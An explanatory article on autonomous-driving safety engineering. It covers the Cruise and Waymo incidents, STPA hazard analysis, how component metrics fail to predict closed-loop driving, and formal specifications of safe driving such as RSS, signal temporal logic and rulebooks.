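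On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the first collision. Its sensors also registered the other car hitting her. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the Cruise car could not have predicted the accident and had slowed only slightly before it hit her. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the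 braking as aggressive. Both descriptions may be right if the car began braking hard only a fraction of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph.

Cruise's cars had a collision detection subsystem that detected crashes and chose a response. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was, depending on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. In this case the subsystem classified a frontal impact with a person as a side collision, and the car dragged her as it pulled over at up to 7.7 mph. Fox Business lists three errors that Exponent found, which concerned the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her and the car's own position.

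Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape along the side of the car, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. But it is safe only if nobody is in front of the car or under it, and the label "side collision" did not establish this. The car had been tracking a pedestrian moments earlier. Even with the wrong label, it might not have dragged the pedestrian if a rule had required it to stay still after a collision until it had accounted for every person it was tracking nearby.

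Cruise spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running simulations to find out whether this could happen again. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that covers two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would have such a collision every 5 to 50 weeks. The recall covered 950 copies of the software, and Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car where it was.

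Regulators did not learn about the dragging straight away. A law firm's report, published by Cruise (2024), found that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met officials on 3 October, but Cruise did not point it out to them. Its staff played, or tried to play, a video of the whole accident, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. An outside investigator would have needed the full recording even to know that the car had moved a second time.

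NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes an investigation of Cruise that the regulator closed after the company had stopped operating. Cruise gave NHTSA 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions. In all five, including the one on 2 October, the car had tried to avoid the person, so it would have passed a test that scored only whether it tried.

### An officer hidden from view

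Waymo filed a recall in November 2026 over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car. When the junction seemed clear, the car entered it and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

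Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) probably describes the same collision. It places the crash in Austin in May 2026, with the exact day redacted, and adds that an officer had directed the other driver into the junction. The Waymo was travelling at 8 mph and slowed to yield, but the cars still collided. Both had to be towed, and nobody reported an injury. The report does not mention anything hiding the officer from view.

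The car's perception must have recognised the signal, or at least a reason to stop, because the car waited at the line. The planner then failed by treating a clear junction as permission to go. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* and TecnoAndroid both conclude that the car did not retain the officer's instruction. They may be right, but the software could also have stored the instruction and treated it as fulfilled once the cross traffic had passed. If the instruction was lost, the car needs to retain it for longer; otherwise, it needs to wait for a new signal before it moves.

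How long an ADS should rely on old information depends on the kind of information. In Tempe, the predictor discarded a pedestrian's past positions too soon, while the software in the Cruise bus crash relied on a forecast for too long. A forecast of a bus's speed may be out of date after a second or two, but an officer's order to stop is valid until an officer cancels it. Lengthening the memory for all objects could prevent a crash like the one in Tempe but make one like the Cruise bus crash more likely.

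### Faults and functional insufficiencies

ISO 26262 covers faults, in which a part breaks or departs from its design, such as a lidar that stops working or a program that does not do what its designers specified. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, in which a part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation.

The Tempe crash was mostly a case of functional insufficiency. The ADS logged no sensor or system failures during the trip. The predictor stopped using the tracking history after each change of label, and the planner suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed the software to do both, so a new Volvo with the same software would have behaved the same way.

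The Cruise bus crash is harder to classify because the same code and crash could count as either a fault or a functional insufficiency, depending on what Cruise's specification contained. It was a fault if the specification required the predictor to update the hidden section of the bus from the visible one and a programmer made a mistake, and a functional insufficiency if nobody had thought of this requirement.

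Engineers often protect against faults by duplicating a part. If each of two sensors fails independently on one trip in 1,000, both fail together on one trip in a million. A second copy of the same predictor doesn't protect against a functional insufficiency, because it makes the same wrong forecast from the same data, as happened when the two Waymo cars hit the same pickup within minutes. A backup helps against this kind of failure only if it works differently from the system it backs up, as the Volvo's own emergency braking did.

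### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, looks for dangers by examining the commands within a system. A common alternative, asking how each part could break and what would happen next, would have revealed little about the Tempe crash, in which no part broke. STPA describes a system as a set of controllers, which may be programs, people or organisations. Each controller issues commands using a process model, its picture of the thing it controls, which it updates from feedback. A command, or the lack of one, is an unsafe control action if it leads to a hazard in some situation.

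The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and which feedback each controller receives. For every command in the diagram, they ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they look for scenarios in which each of these dangerous cases could happen.

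For the Tempe car, the loss is an injury to someone on the road, and the hazard is that the car comes closer to a person in its path than its stopping distance. The command to brake could be unsafe in at least four ways:

- The ADS does not brake for a person who is moving into its path, or withholds hard braking because a crash is already unavoidable.
- The ADS brakes hard for an object that does not exist, and the car behind runs into it.
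- The ADS starts to brake when the person is already too close.
- The ADS releases the brakes before the person is out of the way.

Uber had reason to take the danger of unnecessary braking seriously. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking. Action suppression made unnecessary braking less likely but late braking more likely. In an STPA, Uber's engineers would have listed both dangers together and would have had to justify the trade-off.

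In the last step, analysts ask why the ADS might fail to brake for a person in its path. Its process model might represent the moving person as a stationary object. Analysts who traced this error back through the predictor could have found that changing an object's label removed its tracking history. They would then have needed to ask the perception team how often labels change, a question neither team had to answer to test its own component.

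STPA would also have included the operator as a controller. Uber relied on her to take over in an emergency, so the analysts would have asked what feedback would tell her to do so. The car gave her no warning during the one-second suppression period, which was partly meant to give her time to act. The alert sounded only afterwards, 0.2 seconds before impact. Analysts could find this flaw from a diagram of the system and its timing, without knowing about jaywalkers, label changes or phones. This is probably the best argument that STPA would have helped.

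The diagram would also have shown Uber's ADS and Volvo's emergency braking as two controllers commanding the same brakes. Uber and Volvo already knew about this conflict, but STPA might have led the analysts to ask what would do the Volvo system's job once it was off. Uber would have said the operator, and the analysts would then have had to decide whether a person who watches a mostly reliable system for hours can do that job.

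But hindsight makes STPA look better than it is. Anyone who has read the NTSB's timeline will follow the path from "does not brake" to "loses the tracking history" and ignore the many other paths that were possible before the crash. If a car has eight commands, each with four ways to be unsafe and 25 relevant traffic situations, the analysts have 800 cases to consider before they look for causes. STPA does not estimate how likely each case is, so it would not have identified this one as the first for Uber to fix. The analysts might also have drawn perception and prediction as a single box, in which case the diagram would not have shown the handover between them.

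Finding a danger also doesn't ensure that a company acts on it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of its system's limitations, which suggests that the company knew about at least some of them. Uber had decided to rely on the operator, and it could have recorded that same decision for every entry in an STPA.

The dragging in San Francisco looks like an easier case for STPA, though perhaps only in hindsight. The command is to pull over, and an analyst who asks when this would be dangerous could quickly answer "when somebody is under the car". A fairer test would be to give analysts a car's design from before a crash, without telling them about the crash, and count how many of their scenarios match it and how many do not.

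## Why a better component can make a worse driver

In Tempe, Uber's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, so the car would have passed a test that checked only whether it had detected her. Engineers usually score a component on recorded data and average the results, and the component's score can improve while the car drives worse.

### How engineers score components

Detectors are usually scored by average precision. A detector attaches a confidence to each object it reports, and engineers set a threshold below which reports are discarded. Precision is the share of the remaining reports that match real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Raising the threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies.

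For planners and predictors, the usual score is the distance between the path they output and the path that the driver or road user really took. If the output is the positions p₁ to p_T and the recorded positions are r₁ to r_T, the average displacement error is

(|p₁ − r₁| + … + |p_T − r_T|)/T.

Neither score depends on the consequences of an error. *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that typical metrics treat missing a nearby pedestrian stepping into the road the same as missing an object far away.

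Suppose a street contains 17 parked cars, two people on the pavement and one pedestrian crossing in front of the car. Detector A misses only the crossing pedestrian, so it finds 95 per cent of the objects. Detector B finds her but misses four parked cars on the far side of the road, so it finds 80 per cent. The car brakes if it uses detector B but hits her if it uses detector A. A larger test may not reveal the problem. If 50 of 100,000 objects are pedestrians in the car's path, missing all 50 lowers a detector's recall by only 0.05 percentage points.

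Path errors have the same weakness. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) gives the example of a car that merges into the lane to its left or its right. Both paths can be equally far from the recorded one, even if one leads into another vehicle.

### Self-defeating improvements

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which one learned model uses another's output. They call an update a self-defeating improvement if the new upstream model does better on its own test but a model that depends on it does worse, even after being retrained. Retraining rules out the simplest explanation, that engineers had tuned the downstream model to the old model's errors.

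They divide the downstream model's error into three parts. Let L be the loss (a measure of error) that the downstream model actually has. Let L₁ be the lowest loss that its type of model could achieve with the upstream output, L₂ the lowest that any model could achieve with that output, and L₃ the lowest that any system could achieve. Then

L − L₃ = (L₂ − L₃) + (L₁ − L₂) + (L − L₁).

The upstream error, L₂ − L₃, grows if the new upstream model loses information that the downstream task needs, for example because its own test rewards accuracy on other objects. The downstream approximation error, L₁ − L₂, grows if the new output is more accurate but too complicated for the downstream model to use. The downstream estimation error, L − L₁, grows if the downstream model would need more training data to benefit from the new output. In a self-defeating improvement, at least one of these errors must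 have increased.

With two upstream models, the upstream error also depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose a lidar detector misses five of 100 pedestrians and a camera detector misses eight others, so together they find everyone. If a new camera detector misses only the same five pedestrians as the lidar detector, it is better than the old one, but the pair now misses five people.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on part of a driving system, using street scenes from the KITTI dataset. A network estimated disparity, the shift of each point between the images from two cameras. The system calculated depth from disparity, and separate detectors used the depth to find cars and pedestrians. A new disparity network lowered the average error from 1.28 to 1.21. But after retraining, average precision for cars fell from 39.9 to 38.8 with one type of detector and from 33.6 to 32.8 with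 another. For pedestrians, it fell from 34.4 to 27.6 with the first type and barely changed with the second.

The new network was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were, so the decline for cars is probably an upstream error. The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres. Wu and colleagues suggest that noisier data about distant pedestrians made it harder for the detector to learn what pedestrians look like. When they trained each detector only on nearby pedestrians, switching from the old network to the new one raised average precision from 30.5 to 34.2 for the first detector and from 44.1 to 46.1 for the second. But 34.2 is no better than the first detector's 34.4 with the old network and the full training data.

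This experiment shows that a better component can make another worse, but not that a car would have driven worse, because the system did not drive. The losses for cars were only about one point, so another training run might give a different result.

### Planners that match human paths but drive badly

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) had already found that two models with identical prediction errors could differ dramatically in how well they drove.

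*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) then compared planners on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop test compares a planner's path over eight seconds with the human driver's. In the two closed-loop tests, the planner drives the car for 15 seconds. In one, all other road users repeat their recorded movements, and in the other, vehicles react to the car instead. Each test is scored from 0 to 100.

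| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (both) | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open has the best open-loop score, although its only inputs are the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other road users. The Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule more than 20 years old, has the worst open-loop score but drives better than all four learned planners.

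Changes to a single planner show the same conflict. When Dauner and colleagues cut the Intelligent Driver Model's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 metres per second squared, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, while its closed-loop score in reacting traffic fell from 77 to 54. PDM-Hybrid adds learned corrections to PDM-Closed's path only after the first two seconds, where the simulator's controller ignores them. The corrections doubled the open-loop score without changing how the car drove.

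The mismatch arises partly because there is often more than one good path. A rule-based planner that chooses a different lane from the human driver loses open-loop points even if its lane is safe. A learned planner may choose the human's lane and score well, but leave the road in closed loop as its small errors build up.

These results come from planners of 2023 with perfect perception, so they do not show that rules drive better than learning in general.

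### Closed-loop benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments confirm that path error predicts driving performance poorly, but they find open-loop measures that predict it better. Aich and colleagues tested driving networks in CARLA, a driving simulator, on routes averaging 1.5 kilometres, and found an even weaker link between offline errors and driving performance than earlier studies had. They suggest that this is partly because recorded driving is mostly uneventful, so the average error depends little on how a network handles emergencies.

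They therefore gave more weight to errors in situations where the network was uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they ran the network several times on the same input with random parts switched off and calculated how much its outputs varied. This weighting improved the correlation with driving performance by more than 13 per cent over previous offline metrics. The gain was larger in a real-world test with a small remote-controlled car.

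*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for the same planners on different benchmarks. For seven planners, the rank correlation between path error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36. A correlation of −1 would mean that planners with smaller errors always had higher driving scores, and 0 would mean no relationship. With only seven planners, the result is compatible with anything from a strong relationship to none.

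A more elaborate open-loop score matched closed-loop results much better. NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded traffic, checks a planner's four-second path for collisions, leaving the road, near misses, discomfort and lack of progress. Across eight planners, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short simulated routes. A rough calculation gives an uncertainty range of about 0.5 to 0.98 for that correlation.

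Progress along the route predicted the driving score better (0.83) than avoiding collisions did (0.45), perhaps because nearly all the planners had similar, very high scores for avoiding collisions. SafeDrive was the best planner at avoiding collisions, near misses and leaving the road, but ranked only fifth of eight in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also report that the protocol behind these scores counts slow driving separately, so the cause is unclear.

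An engineer deciding whether to release an update needs to know whether it drives better than the current version. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with PlanTF, a learned planner trained to stand in for one already in use, and updated it with new driving data in 12 training runs. Path error on recorded data was lower than the original planner's after six runs, but closed-loop scores were worse after all 12.

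Two simple release rules, each based on a different measure of path error, would together have approved seven of the updated planners. All seven had lower closed-loop scores than the original, but only three scored lower by more than the uncertainty from testing on 56 scenarios. Conversely, one update increased path error by 1.6 metres in the kinds of scenario left out of its latest training, but raised the closed-loop score there by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

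Two other papers support the case for closed-loop tests. *WorkIng* (2026) presents a benchmark for highway work zones and explains that replaying a recording cannot reveal a trade-off between progress and safety, because the recording fixes the car's progress. *CriticalScenes* (2026) presents a method for generating dangerous scenarios to retrain planners. It cites earlier tests in which planners with strong open-loop results did not necessarily drive robustly in reconstructed real scenes altered to expose unsafe behaviour.

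A closed-loop score is also an imperfect measure of a planner because, as Guan and colleagues warn, it depends partly on the controller, the simulator and chance. According to Wang and colleagues, the same model's driving score in CARLA can vary by about five points between runs, so a smaller difference between two planners' scores may be due to chance.

### Measuring how an error changes the plan

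Planner-aware metrics are meant to weight perception errors by their effect on the car. The planner runs once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and the metric is the difference between the two plans. In the street example, detector B's missed parked cars might not change the plan, but detector A's missed pedestrian changes it greatly. If the correct plan stops the car within 23 metres and the plan made without the pedestrian continues at 50 km/h, the car's two planned positions are about 19 metres apart after three seconds.

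Some planners output probabilities for the car's future positions instead of a single path. For these, the planning KL-divergence measures how much the probabilities change when the planner is given the detected objects instead of the true ones. Another approach weights the detection errors for each object by how sensitive the plan is to it. A simpler method gives more weight to errors on nearby objects and doesn't need a planner.

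The evidence that these metrics are better than average precision is mixed. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 lidar detectors in the same driving system in CARLA, keeping everything else constant, and correlated each metric with the car's driving score and number of collisions. The nuScenes score in the table combines average precision with the accuracy of each detected object's position, size, direction and speed.

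| Metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average difference between plans | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Final difference between plans | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The differences between plans were worse predictors than average precision, especially of collisions. They may have included harmless changes, such as a slightly different path on an empty road. Averaging them over the whole route can also hide a short but dangerous error. Weighting average precision towards nearby objects raised its correlation with collisions to 0.96, but lowered its correlation with the driving score. With 16 detectors, small differences such as 0.81 against 0.78 are not reliable.

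A planner-aware metric also applies only to the planner used to calculate it. If the planning team releases a new version, the perception team has to score its detectors again.

### Stability with an unreliable detector

Another way to connect perception with driving is to model the perception errors and prove properties of the control loop. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this without modelling the neural network. In its model, perception switches at random between modes, such as detecting the car ahead and missing it, and its measurements contain random noise. The switching is a Markov chain, so the chance of changing mode depends only on the current mode.

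Let x contain the car's deviations from its desired distance and speed. In mode i, the controller and the car's motion change x at the rate A_i x, plus noise. The rate of switching from mode i to a different mode j is q_ij, and q_ii is minus the total rate of leaving mode i. The deviations stay bounded on average if there are positive definite matrices P_i such that, for every mode i,

A_iᵀP_i + P_iA_i + Σ_j q_ij P_j < 0.

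Here "< 0" means the matrix on the left is negative definite. Each P_i defines a weighted sum of squared deviations. The first two terms describe how this sum changes while the mode stays the same, and the last describes the effect of switching. If the condition holds, large deviations shrink on average even if they grow in some modes. Noise affects how large the remaining deviations can be, but not whether the condition holds.

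A one-dimensional example shows why average accuracy is not enough. Suppose the deviation shrinks at rate a while the detector sees the car ahead and grows at rate b while it does not. The detector loses the car at rate q and finds it again at rate r. The condition then reduces to

r/b − q/a > 2.

Let a be 1 per second and b be 0.5. One detector has q = 0.5 and r = 4, so it typically loses the car for a quarter of a second. A second detector has q = 0.05 and r = 0.4, so it loses the car a tenth as often, but typically for two and a half seconds. Both miss the car 11 per cent of the time. The first gives 7.5, which meets the condition, but the second gives 0.75, which does not.

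Yan and colleagues used their method to design a cruise controller and compared it with three alternatives in simulation. When perception missed the car ahead about 43 per cent of the time and that car's speed varied, only their controller remained stable.

The proof has important restrictions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails it may still be stable. The model of the car's motion is linear, and engineers must know the switching rates and noise levels in advance, although weather and lighting can change them. The proof also excludes constant errors, such as always reporting a car as too far away. In the cruise example, the controller still receives an estimate of relative speed when perception misses the car. A limit on the average squared deviation does not rule out a collision on a particular trip. Perception contracts, which state limits that perception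 must meet, are meant to give a stronger guarantee.

### When component tests are useful

Despite these problems, engineers have good reasons to test components separately. One is that it is much faster. Schreier and colleagues could calculate the detection metrics in about four minutes, whereas driving one detector through all the routes took three days.

Component tests also help to locate faults. If a simulated car hits a pedestrian, engineers cannot tell from the collision alone whether the detector missed her or the planner failed to respond to the detection. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) emphasises that different parts need different tests, but it also stresses testing how the parts work together.

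The detector experiment showed that component scores can also predict driving performance well, but its conditions were favourable. The planner and controller stayed the same, and the detectors ranged from half-trained to fully trained. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the detection metrics on data from the test drives, so the metrics covered the situations each car had encountered. A team that scores a new detector on old recordings doesn't have this advantage.

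The correlation is more likely to hold if the rest of the system stays the same, the differences in quality are large, and the test data resemble the situations the car will encounter. According to Wang and colleagues, a Waymo team found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of models, but not across families. The difference between path error and the NAVSIM score suggests that the choice of metric also matters.

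Even a strong correlation with driving performance may not be enough to decide on a particular release. The NAVSIM score had a correlation of 0.90 with driving performance but ranked three of the 28 pairs of planners in the wrong order. In the PlanTF experiment, path error ranked the 12 updated planners fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77, but did not show that they all drove worse than the original. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using open-loop tests to catch severe failures and closed-loop tests to decide on a release.

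The definition of good driving in the closed-loop test therefore matters. On Bench2Drive, hitting a pedestrian halves the score for a route. A planner that completes every route but hits a pedestrian on one in ten would score 95, while one that never hits anyone but completes only 90 per cent of each route would score 90.

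## Writing down what safe driving is

Closed-loop tests and proofs both need a definition of good driving. No car can guarantee that it will never collide with anything in ordinary traffic, so the definition can't just be the absence of collisions.

### Why "never collide" fails

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, describe a car on a motorway closely surrounded by other vehicles. If one of them swerves into the car, the car cannot avoid a crash by steering, braking or accelerating. A developer could forbid the car from being in that position, but then it could not use any motorway with more than two lanes. Every system would fail a requirement of absolute safety, so the requirement could not be used to tell a careful system from a reckless one. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated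 Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also states that a single vehicle cannot ensure absolute safety through its own behaviour.

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a weaker requirement. The car must never cause a collision, and it must allow for reasonable mistakes by others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is an interpretation of the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

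- Do not hit the vehicle ahead from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on your right of way if somebody else fails to give it.
- Be careful where you cannot see far.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

For each pair of road users, RSS defines a safe distance along the road and another across it. A situation is dangerous when both distances are too short. RSS then prescribes a "proper response", such as braking at a certain rate, and anyone who fails to respond this way is responsible for a resulting crash.

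### The following distance

Suppose a car is following another in the same lane, and the front car brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond and might even be accelerating during that moment. According to RSS, the gap between them must be at least

d = v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during the response time and afterwards brakes by at least b_r. The front car brakes by at most b_f. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the front car is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the stopping distance vτ + v²/(2b), with ρ as the delay.

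The proof that this distance is enough is by induction. Before the rear car can hit the front car, the gap has to shrink to d. At that moment the proper response begins, and the formula ensures that the rear car can stop in time. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment. The planner therefore only has to check the current gap, not every possible future. If there are several vehicles nearby, it can calculate the acceleration that each one allows and stay within the lowest limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the car-following rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

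Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates by at most 3 metres per second squared and brakes by at least 4, and the front car brakes by at most 8. The table shows the effect of the response time.

| Distance in metres | ρ = 0.5 s | ρ = 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, before braking | 10.4 | 21.5 |
| Rear car, while braking | 57.8 | 66.1 |
| Front car, while braking | 25.0 | 25.0 |
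| Required gap | 43.2 | 62.6 |

The response time includes the time perception takes to detect that the car ahead is braking. Suppose engineers prove the planner safe for a response time of 0.5 seconds, and the perception team then installs a more accurate detector that takes half a second longer. The proof is still mathematically correct, but it no longer applies to the car. The planner still keeps a gap of 43.2 metres, but the car now needs 62.6. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the car would hit the one in front at about 45 km/h. Even if it held its speed during the response time instead of accelerating, it would hit the car in front at about 14 km/h.

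### A school-bus rule in temporal logic

RSS is about collisions, so a car could drive past a loading school bus, keep every RSS distance and still break the law. To specify duties such as stopping for the bus, researchers often use temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. Its main operators are G ("at all times"), F ("at some future time") and U ("until"). *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) surveys the use of temporal logic for traffic rules.

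The duty to stay stopped for a school bus could be written as

G((stopped ∧ signals) → (stopped U ¬signals)),

where "stopped" means that the car is standing at a school bus, "signals" means that the bus's stop signals are on, ∧ means "and", → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". In words, whenever the car is stopped at a school bus with its signals on, it stays stopped until the signals go off.

Even this short formula can give the wrong result. In standard temporal logic, "until" requires the signals to turn off eventually, so a car that waited correctly fails the rule if the test recording ends while the signals are still flashing. An engineer can avoid this by using a weaker "until" or by requiring the car to be stopped whenever the signals are on.

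This kind of logic, linear temporal logic, deals only with the order of events. Metric temporal logic adds deadlines, and signal temporal logic (STL) also compares measured quantities with limits. Let time start when the car stops for the bus, and let v be its speed. If engineers count anything up to 0.2 metres per second as stopped, to allow for sensor noise, the rule in STL is

G(signals → v ≤ 0.2).

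The tolerance needs care too, because at 0.2 metres per second a car could creep 6 metres in 30 seconds without breaking the rule.

### How nearly a car breaks a rule

STL can also give each drive a robustness value, which is positive if the drive satisfies the rule and negative if the drive breaks it. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition. For a limit such as v ≤ 0.2, the value at each moment is the margin, 0.2 − v. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "At all times" takes the smallest value over time, and "at some future time" takes the largest.

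For the school-bus rule, the robustness is the smallest value of 0.2 − v while the signals are on. A car that stands still scores 0.2. One that creeps at 0.15 metres per second scores 0.05, so it only just obeys the rule. A car that drives off at 5 mph, or 2.2 metres per second, scores −2.0. A pass-or-fail test would give the first two cars the same result, but the robustness value shows that the second was close to failing. Engineers can use these values to search for failures in simulation.

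The value depends on how engineers write the rule. A car that rolls forward at 2.2 metres per second for one second gets the same −2.0 as a car that drives all the way past the bus at that speed, because the standard definition uses only the worst moment. Halder and colleagues therefore propose a measure that combines the size of a violation with its duration. Values for different rules also cannot be compared directly when one is a speed margin in metres per second and the other is a distance margin in metres.

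### When two rules conflict

Now add a rule against holding up buses. If the car is in a bus's way, it must clear the way within ten seconds:

G(impeding → F[0,10] ¬impeding).

Suppose the car has stopped for a school bus whose signals stay on for 30 seconds. The software classifies the car as impeding the bus, and the car would have to move 8 metres to clear the way. The making-way rule requires it to do so in the first ten seconds, but the school-bus rule limits it to 0.2 metres per second, or 2 metres in that time. The car cannot satisfy both rules.

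This is a simplified version of the conflict behind Waymo's recall. Software can check whether a set of formulas has a solution, but it will find this conflict only if somebody has written down both rules and allowed for the car to be "impeding" a school bus whose signals are on. If an engineer assumed that a car waiting lawfully never counts as impeding, the formulas would exclude the conflict, but the car's driving software could still produce it.

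One solution is to add an exception to the making-way rule for buses with their signals on. This works for one pair of rules, but Halder and colleagues consider it cumbersome, and often intractable, to list every combination in advance. Another solution is to give each violation a penalty and choose the manoeuvre with the lowest total penalty. Suppose the penalty is 5 points for each metre the car moves while the signals are on, and 1 point for each second it blocks the bus beyond the ten allowed. If the signals stay on for 30 seconds, waiting adds 20 points and moving adds 40, so the car waits. If the planner predicts that the signals will stay on for 60 seconds, waiting adds 50 points, so the car drives off.

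### Ranked rules

Ranking the rules avoids this result. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. A "rulebook" ranks the rules by importance. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

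If every rule has its own rank, the planner compares outcomes by the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break ties. If the school-bus rule ranks above the making-way rule, the car waits for as long as the signals stay on. Waymo's fix, which stopped the software from giving priority to making way, amounts to such a ranking. Writing all the rankings in one rulebook also exposes circular priorities, because a rulebook can represent a circle only by giving every rule in the circle the same rank.

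A rulebook doesn't have to rank every rule against every other rule. In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car can stay in its lane and pass an obstacle closely, or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. If the rulebook doesn't rank clearance against lane keeping, either is allowed. A developer can add a ranking later, and a country can add its own rules, ranked below a shared set, without reversing any preference already in the rulebook.

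A ranking can contain a moral decision. In another example, a car cannot stop before an obstacle in its lane, and swerving would cause a collision with an oncoming vehicle. Censi and colleagues put avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those caused by others, so the car hits the obstacle. They say this captures the idea of RSS. But the person at fault is not always the person who would be hurt most, and a rulebook with harm at the top could lead to a different choice. Writing the ranking down makes this decision visible but does not establish which ranking is right.

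Strict ranking can also give absurd results, because the smallest violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. A car could block a street for an hour to avoid crossing a lane line by a centimetre. Halder and colleagues sort each violation into a limited number of levels and combine the levels into a single number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. They do this mainly so that ordinary optimisation software can handle the ranking, but it also treats differences too small to change the level as ties.

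### Who sets the numbers

The RSS guarantee depends on its parameter values. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared when the planner assumed at most 8, the rear car can keep its 43.2 metres, respond properly and still hit it at about 23 km/h. Assuming 10 raises the required gap to 48.2 metres, and assuming unlimited braking raises it to 68.2 metres, because the car then treats every vehicle ahead as stationary.

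The assumptions about hidden people matter even more. RSS requires a car to plan for road users it cannot see, but lets it ignore "unreasonable" behaviour, such as speeds above a set limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say a car may assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car won't step out. Under that assumption, a car would still comply with RSS if it passed a parked bus at 50 km/h and hit a child who ran out from behind the bus.

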